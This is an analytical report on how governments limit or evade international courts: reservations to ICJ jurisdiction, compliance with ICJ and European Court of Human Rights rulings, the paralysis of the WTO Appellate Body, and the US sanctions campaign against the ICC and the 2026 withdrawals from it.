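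In 2019, Latvia adopted the same combination of six months' notice and immediate amendment. President Egils Levits presented the declaration as a commitment to the rule of law that would also let Latvia defend itself against states violating their obligations, according to the President of Latvia's *Valsts prezidents iesniedz ANO Latvijas deklarāciju par Starptautiskās tiesas obligātās jurisdikcijas atzīšanu*.

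Germany followed in October 2025, amending its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. Nicaragua had objected to Germany's arms supplies to Israel in a diplomatic note on 2 February 2024 and sued on 1 March. Marquardt attributes the amendment to that lawsuit. The German government more vaguely cited "the experience of recent years" in a notice to parliament, the Bundestag's *Änderung der Erklärung über die Anerkennung der obligatorischen Zuständigkeit des Internationalen Gerichtshofs* (2025). The foreign minister's letter to the UN is dated 21 October 2025. Germany filed its objections to Nicaragua's case the same day, according to *International Court of Justice to hear Germany's objections in Nicaragua's Gaza genocide* (Aydogan, 2026).

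The new German terms do not apply to Nicaragua's suit, so Germany has had to rely on other arguments. At hearings in September 2026, it argued that no dispute existed because Nicaragua had sued before Germany could respond (JURIST, *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel*, 2026). Britain won its case in 2016 with a similar argument.

### Time to negotiate, or a way out?

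All these governments say they want a chance to talk before going to court. Alan Duncan, the British minister who announced the 2017 change, pointed out that prior notice is normal in British litigation and common in treaties. Canada made no public statement when it changed its declaration, but an official told a Senate committee the following February that the clause would encourage negotiation and save the Court's time.

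This argument has some merit. The UN conventions against torture and on discrimination against women also require states to try negotiation first, and a government that learns of a claim only when it reads the application has had no chance to settle it. But a party to the torture convention needs a year to leave, so it can't escape during the talks. Neither Duncan nor the Canadian official addressed what happens when a government demands notice and then uses it to block the case. Canada has not promised to keep its declaration unchanged during the six months.

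Penny calls Canada's acceptance "compulsory in name only". He argues that, in practice, a claimant now needs Canada's consent to each case, as it would if Canada had no declaration. Barelli thinks Britain's terms amount in practice to leaving compulsory jurisdiction. Robert Kolb, a specialist on these reservations whom Penny cites, is also worried about the clauses but will not assume that Britain means to abuse them.

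No government has yet used a six-month notice to block a case, but governments have often changed their declarations to stop a particular country from suing them. Britain did this against Mauritius and, in the 1950s, against Saudi Arabia. Australia appears to have done it in 1952 and 2002. A government with a weak case and six months' warning would probably consider doing the same.

Poland's 2024 declaration suggests that the critics are right about combining a notice requirement with amendments that take effect immediately. Poland also requires six months' notice, but its own amendments take six months to come into effect. If a claimant gives notice on 1 March and Poland amends its declaration the next day, the claimant can file on 1 September, one day before the amendment takes effect. Poland gets time to negotiate but still has to face the case if the talks fail. Under the Canadian version,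 a government with a weak case has less reason to compromise, and may even feel pressed to block the suit before the talks end.

The practical loss is smaller than the criticism might imply, because only three states have sued Canada under the optional clause since 1930. Canada would also lose some goodwill each time it blocked a case after receiving notice, and would reveal its doubts about its own case. Penny suggests that Canada should either give up this right or withdraw its declaration altogether.

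### What reciprocity costs

A reservation also limits the state that makes it. In the 1950s, France sued Norway on behalf of French holders of Norwegian bonds. France's declaration excluded matters that France itself considered domestic. Norway had no such reservation, but it was entitled to rely on France's and did so. The Court held in 1957 that it had no jurisdiction.

By the same logic, Canada probably has to give six months' notice before suing another state under the optional clause. During that time, a defendant that can amend its declaration immediately could do so to block Canada's case. The British government has said that it is content for the requirement to apply to its own claims. The requirement does Canada little harm, since it has never sued anyone under the clause and has recently relied on treaties to bring cases against Syria and Iran.

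Reciprocity does not extend to how quickly a state may change or end its declaration, as the United States found in 1984. Some states have promised to wait, usually six months, before their changes take effect. If Canada gives one of them notice of a claim, that state must change its declaration almost at once to avoid it, while Canada can avoid that state's claims by changing its declaration as late as the last day. Spain guarded against this problem in 1990 with a six-month waiting period that shrinks to match that of any state with a shorter one. Penny expects more governments to claim a right of immediate change because of this imbalance.

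### Could the Court strike these clauses down?

The Court has never ruled on the British or Canadian combination, and its past decisions favour the governments. It has said that states are "absolutely free" to make declarations or not, and to attach conditions. It has also applied reservations aimed at particular opponents. In the Norwegian case, it applied France's self-judging clause without deciding whether the clause was valid, because neither side had challenged it.

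Some jurists object that a state cannot accept compulsory jurisdiction while keeping the power to refuse each case. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge, made this argument in 1957 about self-judging reservations, which let the state itself decide whether they apply. Kolb extends it to clauses designed to let a state evade jurisdiction at will. Canada's terms are not fully analogous to self-judging reservations, because the Court can still decide whether the claimant gave notice and whether Canada changed its declaration before the filing.

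Even if the judges found the reservation invalid, that might not help the claimant. Lauterpacht thought that an invalid reservation of this kind invalidated the whole declaration, and Schwebel said the same of Canada's fisheries clause, because Canada would not have accepted jurisdiction without it. Without a declaration, the court has no jurisdiction under the optional clause. The claimant would benefit only if the judges removed the reservation and held Canada to the rest of its declaration, which is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on consent.

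Barelli considers a milder remedy, in which a "courageous" Court would require reasonable notice even from a state that claims the right to amend its declaration immediately. He expects the notice period to be six months at most, and concludes that Britain could still avoid the Court's jurisdiction. That seems too pessimistic. With a full six months, Britain would be in Poland's position, and a claimant who filed on the first permitted day would usually do so before the amendment took effect. The larger obstacle is that the Court, in its 2016 ruling against Colombia, remarked that a state is free to provide for withdrawing its declaration with immediate effect.

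## How often do governments obey rulings they dislike?

A government that loses a case still has to decide whether to obey the ruling, even if it withdraws or adds reservations. In 2018 Abdulqawi Yusuf, then president of the International Court of Justice, called compliance with its judgments "nearly total", though sometimes late. A few years later Webb examined 20 final judgments from the preceding decade in *Patience and Perseverance* and found full compliance with only five. Much of the difference between these assessments comes from what people count as compliance and when they check.

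### What counts as compliance

Compliance is easiest to verify when a court orders a payment. In 2018 the ICJ ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica $378,890.59 for environmental damage, and Nicaragua paid on 8 March that year. Compliance with an order to negotiate is much harder to judge. In 1997 the Court told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith over a half-built system of dams on the Danube. The talks broke down in 1998 and later resumed. Slovakia asked the Court for a further judgment, then dropped that request in 2017. The two countries have arguably been complying ever since, though they have not built what their treaty required.

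The answer also depends on when a study measures compliance. In 2002 the ICJ awarded the Bakassi Peninsula to Cameroon and told Nigeria to withdraw its forces without delay. Nigeria refused at first, and agreed to leave only in 2006, after UN mediation. It would therefore count as noncompliant in a 2004 study but compliant in a 2008 one. Italy, by contrast, complied at first but later stopped. The ICJ held in 2012 that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue it, and Italy's parliament soon passed a law to block such suits. In 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court found that blocking them was incompatible with the right of access to justice, and the suits continued.

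Nobody keeps an official record of what happens after an ICJ judgment, so researchers rely on press reports and diplomatic letters. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, assumed compliance where he had little data and found no public complaint. That is sensible, but it probably overstates compliance by governments whose opponents have given up complaining. Webb's evidence is also thin in places. One of her five cases of full compliance is a 2013 ruling on the land around a temple that Cambodia and Thailand both claimed, but the news article she cites to show that they accepted it dates from 2011, two years before the ruling. Another is Uganda's debt to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, although Uganda had paid only the first of five $65 million instalments.

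### The ICJ's final judgments

Early studies found open defiance rare. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) quotes a 2004 book by Constanze Schulte, which found only four cases in which a state openly and wilfully disregarded a judgment. The states were Albania, which refused to compensate Britain for damage to its warships; Iceland, in a dispute over fishing limits; Iran, over the American hostages; and the United States, over Nicaragua. Schulte thought that later events or partial compliance had softened the effect even in these cases.

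Paulson's figures are less encouraging. He found full compliance with about 80% of judgments from 1946 to 1987 and 60% from 1987 to 2004. The later period had only 14 judgments, so three more cases of full compliance would have erased the decline. He found shortcomings in the Nigerian and Danube cases, a border dispute between El Salvador and Honduras, and the American death-row cases. More surprisingly, he also found them in Libya's 1994 withdrawal from the Aouzou Strip, because of later reports of Libyan nationals and Libyan-backed rebels there.

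Webb's more recent count divides the judgments as follows: five met with full compliance, four with partial compliance, four with none, and five that imposed no obligation. These add up to 18, and she does not classify the other two. The rate one gets from these numbers depends heavily on the denominator:

| Measure | Judgments | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance, out of all 20 | 5 of 20 | 25% |
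| Full compliance, where she found an obligation | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Full or partial compliance, where she found an obligation | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| Full or partial compliance, treating "no obligation" as compliance | 14 of 18 | 78% |

The last figure is close to a 2014 estimate by Joan Donoghue, then an ICJ judge, that states had complied with perhaps three-quarters of the Court's judgments. She added that the estimate depended on how one categorised the cases.

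Some of Webb's classifications are debatable. She lists Nicaragua's claim to a larger continental shelf under partial compliance, although Colombia won that case in 2023 and it is hard to see what the ruling required of either side. She counts a 2023 judgment for Iran against the United States as a failure because nobody had reported compensation talks by that October, seven months after the ruling. Kenya's noncompliance is clearer, since in 2021 it rejected the Court's sea boundary with Somalia and stood by its original claim.

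A government can partly comply by obeying a narrow reading of the order. Colombia read the 2022 ruling as an order to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels, not to take its navy out of Nicaragua's waters. After losing in 2019, Pakistan gave India consular access to Kulbhushan Jadhav, an imprisoned Indian national, and passed a law allowing him to appeal. India says the law does not provide the effective review that the Court required.

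Governments ignored about a third of the 13 judgments in which Webb found an obligation. This is worse than one would expect from the early studies, but the difference could easily be due to chance, given so few cases, or to stricter grading.

### Japan and the whaling judgment

Webb also lists Japan's response to a 2014 judgment on whaling as non-compliance, but the full story is harder to classify.

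The International Whaling Commission, which manages whaling under a 1946 treaty, has banned commercial hunting since the mid-1980s. The treaty lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan used them for an Antarctic programme called JARPA II and sold the meat. Australia sued in 2010. On 31 March 2014 the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, because the programme's design did not fit its stated aims. The judges ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II. They did not forbid research whaling itself, but said they expected Japan to consider their reasoning before granting any future permits.

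Japan said it would obey the ruling, ended JARPA II and killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. Then it designed a new programme with a quota of 333 minke whales a year, well below JARPA II's target of about 850. In October 2015, shortly before the ships sailed, it added the reservation on marine living resources to its optional-clause declaration. The reservation covers research as well as hunting, so Australia could no longer use the clause to ask the court whether the new programme was more scientific than the old one. In 2017 Japan proposed another research hunt, in the north-west Pacific.

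In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced that December that it would leave, and its membership ended on 30 June 2019. The next day its ships began hunting whales commercially in Japanese waters. At the same time Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic, as Australia had long wanted.

Japan did what the 2014 order literally required, but it also resumed whaling under another name and blocked the most obvious route to a second case. Webb's grade is fair if compliance means accepting the Court's reasoning, but too harsh if it means carrying out the order. Japan's withdrawal from the whaling commission is weak evidence of anger at the Court, because it came more than four years after the judgment and three months after Japan lost a vote in the commission.

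### Refusing to appear

Some governments reject a case before the court rules on it. Paulson cites an earlier count of 28 ICJ cases that reached a significant stage between 1947 and 1987. In ten of them, a state refused to appear or take part in some way. The practice then became rarer, but Webb notes that Kenya, Venezuela and Russia have since failed to appear.

China did the same in an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States that join the treaty accept compulsory settlement of many disputes, but they may exclude some, including those over sea boundaries, as China did in 2006. When the Philippines began a case over the South China Sea in January 2013, China refused to take part, arguing that the case was really about boundaries and the ownership of islands.

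The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a case to continue without one of the parties. China sent no lawyers and appointed no arbitrator, but in December 2014 it published a long paper arguing that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction. The arbitrators treated this as a formal objection, held a hearing on it and decided they could hear much of the case. In July 2016 they ruled that China had no historic rights to resources within the area it claimed in the South China Sea and had violated the Philippines' rights in its own waters. China's foreign ministry called the award "null and void".

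Webb notes a practical concession: China has since let Filipino fishers return at times to Scarborough Shoal, a disputed area. This is hard to credit to the ruling. In 2023 the Philippine coastguard cut through a 300-metre floating barrier that China's coastguard was policing there. Rodrigo Duterte, who became Philippine president days before the ruling, had also dismissed it as a "piece of paper".

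Two days after Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine sued it at the ICJ under the Genocide Convention over Russia's claim that it was stopping a genocide in eastern Ukraine. Like China, Russia skipped the hearing, held that March, but sent a written argument against jurisdiction. On 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia could not take the decision into account because both parties had to consent, but Russia had already consented by joining the convention, which contains a clause giving the Court jurisdiction.

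Russia later joined the proceedings, with some success. Beamguard notes in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* that the judges eventually found they had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. Russia had a serious legal argument but chose not to make it in person when the Court was deciding on the order. Appearing earlier probably would not have changed the course of the war, which continued regardless.

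Paulson found that a state's willingness to appear in court was directly related to its compliance, probably because a government that means to ignore a ruling has less reason to send lawyers. There are exceptions in both directions. Russia boycotted a law-of-the-sea arbitration over its seizure of a Greenpeace ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, but after the tribunal awarded the Netherlands €5.4 million in 2017, the two governments announced a settlement in 2019. Venezuela at first stayed away from Guyana's ICJ case over their disputed territory and later took part, yet it said that it "categorically rejects" the court's interim order of May 2025 (Magliveras 2025).

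### Provisional measures

Governments obey the International Court of Justice's provisional measures less often than its final judgments. In 2004, Schulte found a stark contrast between the two. The usual estimate today is that states comply with about half of provisional measures.

Several writers repeat this figure, but it mostly comes from one count. Garay and colleagues and Beamguard both take it from a November 2023 article in which the lawyer Matei Alexianu put compliance at around 50% and falling. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) gives the same rate for cases since 2001. The figure could be checked independently using the dataset that Vosloo compiled for *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024), which covers compliance from 1947 to the end of 2023.

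An interim order often requires a government to stop at once, in the middle of a war or just before an execution. These orders have become more common. Saengkrai and Yüksel (2026), in *The LaGrand effect*, found that applicants had requested interim orders (provisional measures) in two of the Court's first 40 cases, up to 1970, but in 60 of 164 by March 2024. According to Garay and colleagues, the Court made eight such orders in the year to July 2024, compared with ten in its first fifty years.

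Garay and colleagues stress three recent failures to comply. The ICJ ordered Myanmar in 2020 to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the government has continued to attack them. Russia ignored the court's 2022 order to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. In 2024 the court made three orders against Israel over Gaza, the last requiring it to halt its offensive in Rafah, and Israel did not comply.

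Governments are much more willing to file reports. According to Völkerrechtsblog, states have obeyed 100% of the Court's orders to report on their compliance. Myanmar submitted twelve reports, almost 1,600 pages in all, while the attacks went on, so counting reports as compliance would be badly misleading. Until recently outsiders could not read the reports, but a rule in force since February 2026 requires the Court to publish them unless a party objects and the judges agree to withhold them. The Court published Myanmar's reports a few weeks before the rule took effect.

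Orders can have some effect even when governments don't comply. Alexianu (2024) points out in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* that Israel's attorney general warned, just before the first hearings, that calls to harm civilians might be criminal. The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions that referred to the order against Russia. These effects fell far short of what the judges ordered.

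### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights has much better records because the Committee of Ministers, a political body made up of its member governments, supervises every judgment against a state. The government usually has to pay the applicant and put right the individual wrong. It may also have to change the law or practice that caused the violation. The Committee closes the case only when it considers all of this done.

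A judgment is "leading" if the Committee identifies it as the first to raise a particular human rights problem in a country. Later cases about the same problem are called "repetitive". A leading judgment on overcrowded prisons, for example, may require a government to build cells or change its sentencing laws, and hundreds of prisoners may win similar cases while it delays.

European Implementation Network and Democracy Reporting International's *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* counts 650 leading judgments of the European Court of Human Rights against EU states that had not been fully implemented by 1 January 2025. Of the leading judgments delivered against these states in the previous ten years, 45.7% were still open. Hungary had the highest share, at 74%, and Romania had the largest number, at 111. Finland cut its backlog from nine cases to one in two years.

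The 45.7% of these judgments that were still open include rulings only weeks old, so the figure overstates how often EU governments defy them. If judgments arrived at a steady pace and governments took exactly five years to implement each one, half of a decade's judgments would be open on any given day, even though governments eventually obeyed all of them. The average implementation time is five years and four months. A reform that takes this long may come too late to help a prisoner or an asylum seeker.

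The figures for all member states look more encouraging. The Committee closed 949 cases in 2025, up from 894 the year before, according to the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026). Only 194 were leading cases, but that was a fifth more than in 2024. The number of closures is not a compliance rate, because one reform can let the Committee close a leading case and many repetitive ones together.

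Some governments refuse outright to comply. Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022, has stopped cooperating altogether. It accounts for almost 44% of the cases awaiting implementation and owes more than €3 billion in compensation and interest. Turkey still cooperates in general but has not released the philanthropist Osman Kavala, whose release the Court called for in 2019. The Committee discussed his case at every one of its regular and human rights meetings in 2025.

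### Do high rates show that courts change behaviour?

Political scientists have long objected to relying on compliance rates, because governments choose which commitments to accept and tend to choose ones they expect to keep. Courts are especially prone to this selection effect because a government can refuse jurisdiction, exclude its riskiest disputes or settle before judgment. The cases that judges decide are therefore not a fair sample of disputes.

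A court's compliance rate can rise without any government behaving better if governments that would disobey its rulings stay out of court. Suppose 100 governments each face a lawsuit, and 60 would obey any ruling while 40 would disobey. If the court heard every case, its compliance rate would be 60%. If 30 of the 40 kept themselves out of court, it would hear 70 cases and the rate would be 86%.

Webb thinks governments complied in all but one of 15 cases that reached a final decision under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, generally quite quickly. She suggests that many of the disputes were technical and confined to a single issue, such as the release of a ship, and that the parties had a choice of tribunal. The exception was the South China Sea case, in which a great power was defending claims it cared strongly about and believed it had kept out of court.

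The selection of cases can also lower a compliance rate. The ICJ now allows any party to the Genocide Convention to sue another over genocide, even if the victims are not its own citizens. The Gambia used this rule against Myanmar, and South Africa used it against Israel. If such cases bring in governments that nobody could previously have sued, the compliance rate will fall even if the Court's influence on everyone else stays the same. This probably explains some of the recent decline in compliance with provisional measures.

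The evidence counts against the simplest version of the objection, that a high compliance rate mainly reflects consent. If it did, governments that jointly sent a dispute to the ICJ should obey much more reliably than those sued under an old treaty, but Webb reports that previous studies found little or no correlation between the type of consent and compliance. Llamzon (2008), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, also disputes the idea that weak consent leads to non-compliance. Three of the troubled cases on Paulson's list, over the Danube dams, the Aouzou Strip and the border between El Salvador and Honduras, reached the Court by special agreement. Governments may save such agreements for disputes they have failed to settle any other way, which would make those judgments harder to carry out. This does not rule out selection by subject,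 which is harder to test because nobody can observe how courts would have ruled in cases they never heard.

Defenders of the courts reply that compliance often takes a long time, and that outside pressure and better administration can speed it up. Their best example is Nigeria's withdrawal from Bakassi, which followed four years of work by the UN secretary-general's office and a joint commission with Cameroon. El Salvador and Honduras finished marking their border in 2006, 14 years after the judgment.

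Governments that appear to obey a ruling years later sometimes act for other reasons. Webb counts Greece as having complied with a 2011 ruling that it had wrongly objected to Macedonia joining NATO, because in 2019 Greece became the first state to ratify Macedonia's membership. But by then Macedonia had agreed to change its name to North Macedonia, which settled Greece's original complaint.

The evidence on capacity is stronger in Europe, where the same court supervises countries with very different administrations. Czechia set up a well-organised office to coordinate its response to judgments and has kept implementing them quickly despite a surge of new rulings against it. Ukraine got 97 cases closed in 2025, during a war. The Committee of Ministers also closed more cases after it gave its supervision staff more resources.

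Capacity helps most when a government is willing to comply. European Implementation Network and Democracy Reporting International find that cooperation with national authorities has worked where political will was not the main obstacle, but that reforms of the courts, prisons and minority rights often stall. Across the EU, the share of leading judgments from the previous decade that were still open rose from 37.5% in the first edition of their report in 2021 to 45.7% in January 2025, even though more help was available to governments.

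## How do governments act against the court itself?

When a government disobeys a judgment, the court can still hear other cases. Turkey has kept Osman Kavala in prison in defiance of the European Court of Human Rights, but the court still rules on complaints against Turkey and 45 other countries. A government can go further and disable the court by removing something every case depends on, such as a legal mandate, enough judges or a working bank account. This can also protect the government from cases that nobody has brought yet.

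### Zimbabwe and the southern African tribunal

In 2005 the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of about fifteen states, opened a tribunal in Windhoek, Namibia, where people who had no remedy left at home could sue their governments. In October 2007 Mike Campbell, a white Zimbabwean farmer, challenged the seizure of his farm under President Robert Mugabe's land reform, and 77 other farmers later joined him. They had little hope in Zimbabwe's courts because a 2005 constitutional amendment had barred owners from contesting such seizures and denied them compensation for the land itself.

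The tribunal ruled on 28 November 2008 in *Campbell v. Zimbabwe*. All five judges held that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to a court, and four also found racial discrimination. The tribunal ordered the government to protect the farmers still on their land and to compensate three it had evicted.

Mugabe called the ruling "nonsense", and the seizures continued. The tribunal reported Zimbabwe's disobedience to the Summit of SADC's heads of state, which had the power to act on it. In August 2009 Zimbabwe's justice minister announced that the tribunal had never had jurisdiction, because too few states had ratified its protocol. This argument was weak because SADC's members had amended their treaty in 2001 so that the protocol needed no separate ratification, and Zimbabwe had sent lawyers to defend the case.

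Until then, Zimbabwe's conduct was ordinary non-compliance. But in August 2010 the SADC Summit, instead of acting against Zimbabwe, ordered a review of the tribunal and stopped it from taking new cases. The consultants who carried out the review concluded that the tribunal was lawfully established, but in May 2011 the leaders extended the suspension and declined to reappoint or replace the judges. In 2014 they adopted a new protocol for a tribunal that would hear only disputes between states, which SADC governments almost never bring against each other. Ten years later, too few governments had ratified the protocol for it to take effect.

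Zimbabwe needed the other leaders' agreement to do this. They probably saw that a tribunal where individuals could bring cases might rule against them next.

South Africa's courts undid a little of the damage. In 2013 its Constitutional Court let farmers enforce a costs order from the tribunal against Zimbabwean government property in South Africa. In 2018 it held that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully in helping to suspend the tribunal and signing the 2014 protocol. The court could order South Africa to withdraw its signature, but it could not restore the tribunal.

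### The United States and the WTO's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization (WTO) designed its dispute system to have two stages. A temporary panel decides first, and the loser may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Members serve four years and can serve four more. The WTO's governments appoint them by consensus, which means that no government present formally objects, so a single government can block every appointment.

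American governments of both parties had complained about the Appellate Body for years. They said it wrote new obligations into trade agreements, especially by restricting American duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. They also said it treated its own rulings as precedent and missed its 90-day deadline. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, and criticised rulings Chang had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. Seats emptied as terms ran out, and on 10 December 2019 two of the last three members left. The remaining member could not hear appeals alone, and her term ended a year later.

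Because the appeals body has no members, a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing. A panel's ruling normally becomes binding unless every government, including the winner, agrees to reject it, but it cannot become binding while an appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call such an appeal an "appeal into the void". Indonesia made one in 2022 after losing a case that the European Union brought against its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. By the mid-2020s about thirty appeals were stuck.

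Other governments tried to address the American complaints. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted rules that would have enforced the deadline and established that the body's rulings were not precedents. The United States replied that the body had ignored the existing rules, so new ones would not help. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. Unlike Zimbabwe, the United States broke no rule by doing so. By early 2025, 130 members backed a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States had rejected it more than eighty times.

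In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It relies on an existing WTO rule that lets two governments agree to binding arbitration. Participants promise in advance to send appeals between them to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. When Britain joined in June 2025, the arrangement covered 57 WTO members, counting the EU's states separately, and more than half of world trade. By that July it had decided only two appeals, over Colombian duties on frozen chips and Chinese court orders in patent disputes. That number understates its effect, because a participant that cannot block a panel's ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body may accept the ruling, as China did in 2023 in a case about duties on Japanese steel. But the United States, India and Indonesia had stayed out, so governments with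 claims against them could not use the arrangement.

### The ICC's warrants and the American sanctions

The International Criminal Court (ICC) is separate from the ICJ, though both sit in The Hague. It tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other atrocities. It can prosecute nationals of its member states wherever they commit these crimes, and anyone who commits them on a member's territory. A government tends to treat a warrant for its leader as a judgment on itself.

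In March 2023 the ICC issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children to Russia. In 2024 it issued warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, his former defence minister Yoav Gallant and a Hamas commander over the war in Gaza. Russia, Israel and the United States are not members.

The United States has no vote on the ICC's judges or mandate, so it could not use the methods that worked against the other two bodies. It used its financial power instead. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions on people connected with the court, starting with the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Sanctions freeze a person's American assets and cut them off from the American financial system. By August 2026 they covered nine of the 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors and Khan, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal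 Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*. The administration also sanctioned a UN human rights expert and three Palestinian rights groups. (The ICC's members removed Khan in July 2026 for serious misconduct, which had nothing to do with the sanctions.)

On 13 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the ICC. Human Rights Voices' *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court's Threat* (2026) reproduces a State Department release listing the measures under consideration. American diplomats would urge members to leave the court, and countries that relied on American aid but refused to reject the court's authority over Americans would face "increased scrutiny". The department was also considering visa bans and further sanctions.

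On 9 October the administration sanctioned the whole court. Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). The sanctions are already in force, although some later reports say they start on 7 April 2027. Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) explains that the US Treasury issued licences allowing certain dealings with the court until that date, including salaries, rent and members' contributions. The licences delay the sanctions' full effect, which Rubio said would give member states time to offer a solution. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the delay an ultimatum.

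The sanctions have already affected people outside the court. A project to provide medical care for victims of crimes was delayed by more than a year after a partner organisation pulled out, according to ABC News' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* (2026).

### Which countries have left?

Seven countries gave notice of withdrawal from the ICC in 2026, but none has left yet. Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the notice, unless the country names a later date. News reports have confused giving notice with leaving. The Associated Press (2026), for example, reported in June that Niger had "formally left", though it went on to say that Niger's letter had only triggered the process.

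As the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General keeps its official records. The UN's notices for four of the countries, *Niger : Retrait* (2026), *Burkina Faso* (2026), *Mali* (2026) and *Chad* (2026), establish the dates and quote the reasons for withdrawal. Amnesty International's *Venezuela* (2026) gives Venezuela's dates, and TASS's *Tajikistan officially informs UN of decision to withdraw from ICC* (2026) gives Tajikistan's, citing the UN document. Naoero, the Pacific island state called Nauru until July, announced at the UN on 22 September that it would leave the court and promised to file its withdrawal before its president left New York, according to Anews' *Naoero president tells UN General Assembly country will withdraw from ICC* (2026).

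| Country | Notice received | Takes effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 | Others have exploited the court and turned it from its purpose |
| Burkina Faso | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | The court has become selective and politicised |
| Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | Political exploitation of the court hinders fair justice |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 | Bias against African and Latin American countries |
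| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 | Modest results and a persistent focus on Africa, whose own courts can now do the work |
| Naoero | Between 22 September and 23 November 2026 | One year after receipt | The court's "increasing irrelevance" |
| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 | None reported |

All seven countries are therefore still among the court's 125 members, as Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) confirms. Before this, only Burundi and the Philippines had completed a withdrawal.

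Leaving the court will not end the investigations already open in Mali and Venezuela. Article 127 goes further than the *Nottebohm* rule by also requiring a former member to keep cooperating with investigations that began while it belonged. Venezuela's exit may be open to challenge. Opinio Juris' *Venezuela's Firm and Unwavering Decision to Leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) raises the question of whether Venezuela's interim authorities, in office since the United States removed Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, can validly withdraw the country.

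The American campaign had less to do with these withdrawals than the sequence of events suggests. The three Sahel states, Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali, announced their plans in September 2025 and gave notice weeks before Rubio's announcement. Venezuela had also announced its decision in 2025, though Washington's influence over the new authorities may have affected the timing. Just Security's *Why the Trump Administration is Pushing States to Quit the ICC* identifies Chad as the only one of the first five that had not already signalled it would leave. ABC News reports that Chad cited the United States in its decision, although the extract the UN published does not mention it. After Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that countries should leave immediately, only Naoero followed that week, according to Reuters' *Trump tells countries to quit ICC. Few follow his lead*.

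Several of these governments had their own reasons for withdrawing. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) points out that the three Sahel juntas face growing condemnation for mass killings by their forces. The ICC ruled in March 2026 that Tajikistan had failed to arrest Putin when he visited in October 2025. This ruling may explain Tajikistan's exit better than American pressure does, but Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026) notes that the official statements do not establish the motive.

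### Hungary changes its mind

Hungary came within days of becoming the third country to leave the court. In 2025 Viktor Orbán's government hosted Netanyahu on a state visit without arresting him, and announced that it would quit what Orbán called a "political court". The UN recorded Hungary's notice in early June 2025, so the withdrawal was due to take effect at the start of June 2026.

By then Hungary had a new prime minister, Péter Magyar, who submitted a bill on 25 May 2026 to stay in the court. Parliament passed it two days later, as ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remain a Member of the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) records that the country took back its notice of withdrawal on 29 May. Hungary therefore remained a member when the withdrawal would have taken effect in June.

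Gambia also revoked its notice of withdrawal before it took effect. The waiting period lets a new government or a national court reverse the decision without the country having to rejoin the treaty.

### Consent and selective justice

Rubio sets out the American objection in *Why We're Dismantling the ICC*, arguing that Americans never agreed to a court that could try their soldiers and officials under laws they do not control. He points to the investigation of American forces in Afghanistan that the ICC opened in 2020, and predicts that the court will prosecute border agents and marines.

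Just Security replies that the ICC has jurisdiction because more than 120 countries made the sovereign decision to let it investigate atrocities on their territory. The court must also defer to genuine national investigations, and it has signalled that it will not pursue American conduct in Afghanistan, though the State Department complains that the court has never closed those cases. The only active ICC work that the administration opposes concerns Israel. Rubio's essay leaves that out, but Trump said at a cabinet meeting in July that the campaign was about "trying to defend Bibi and various other people".

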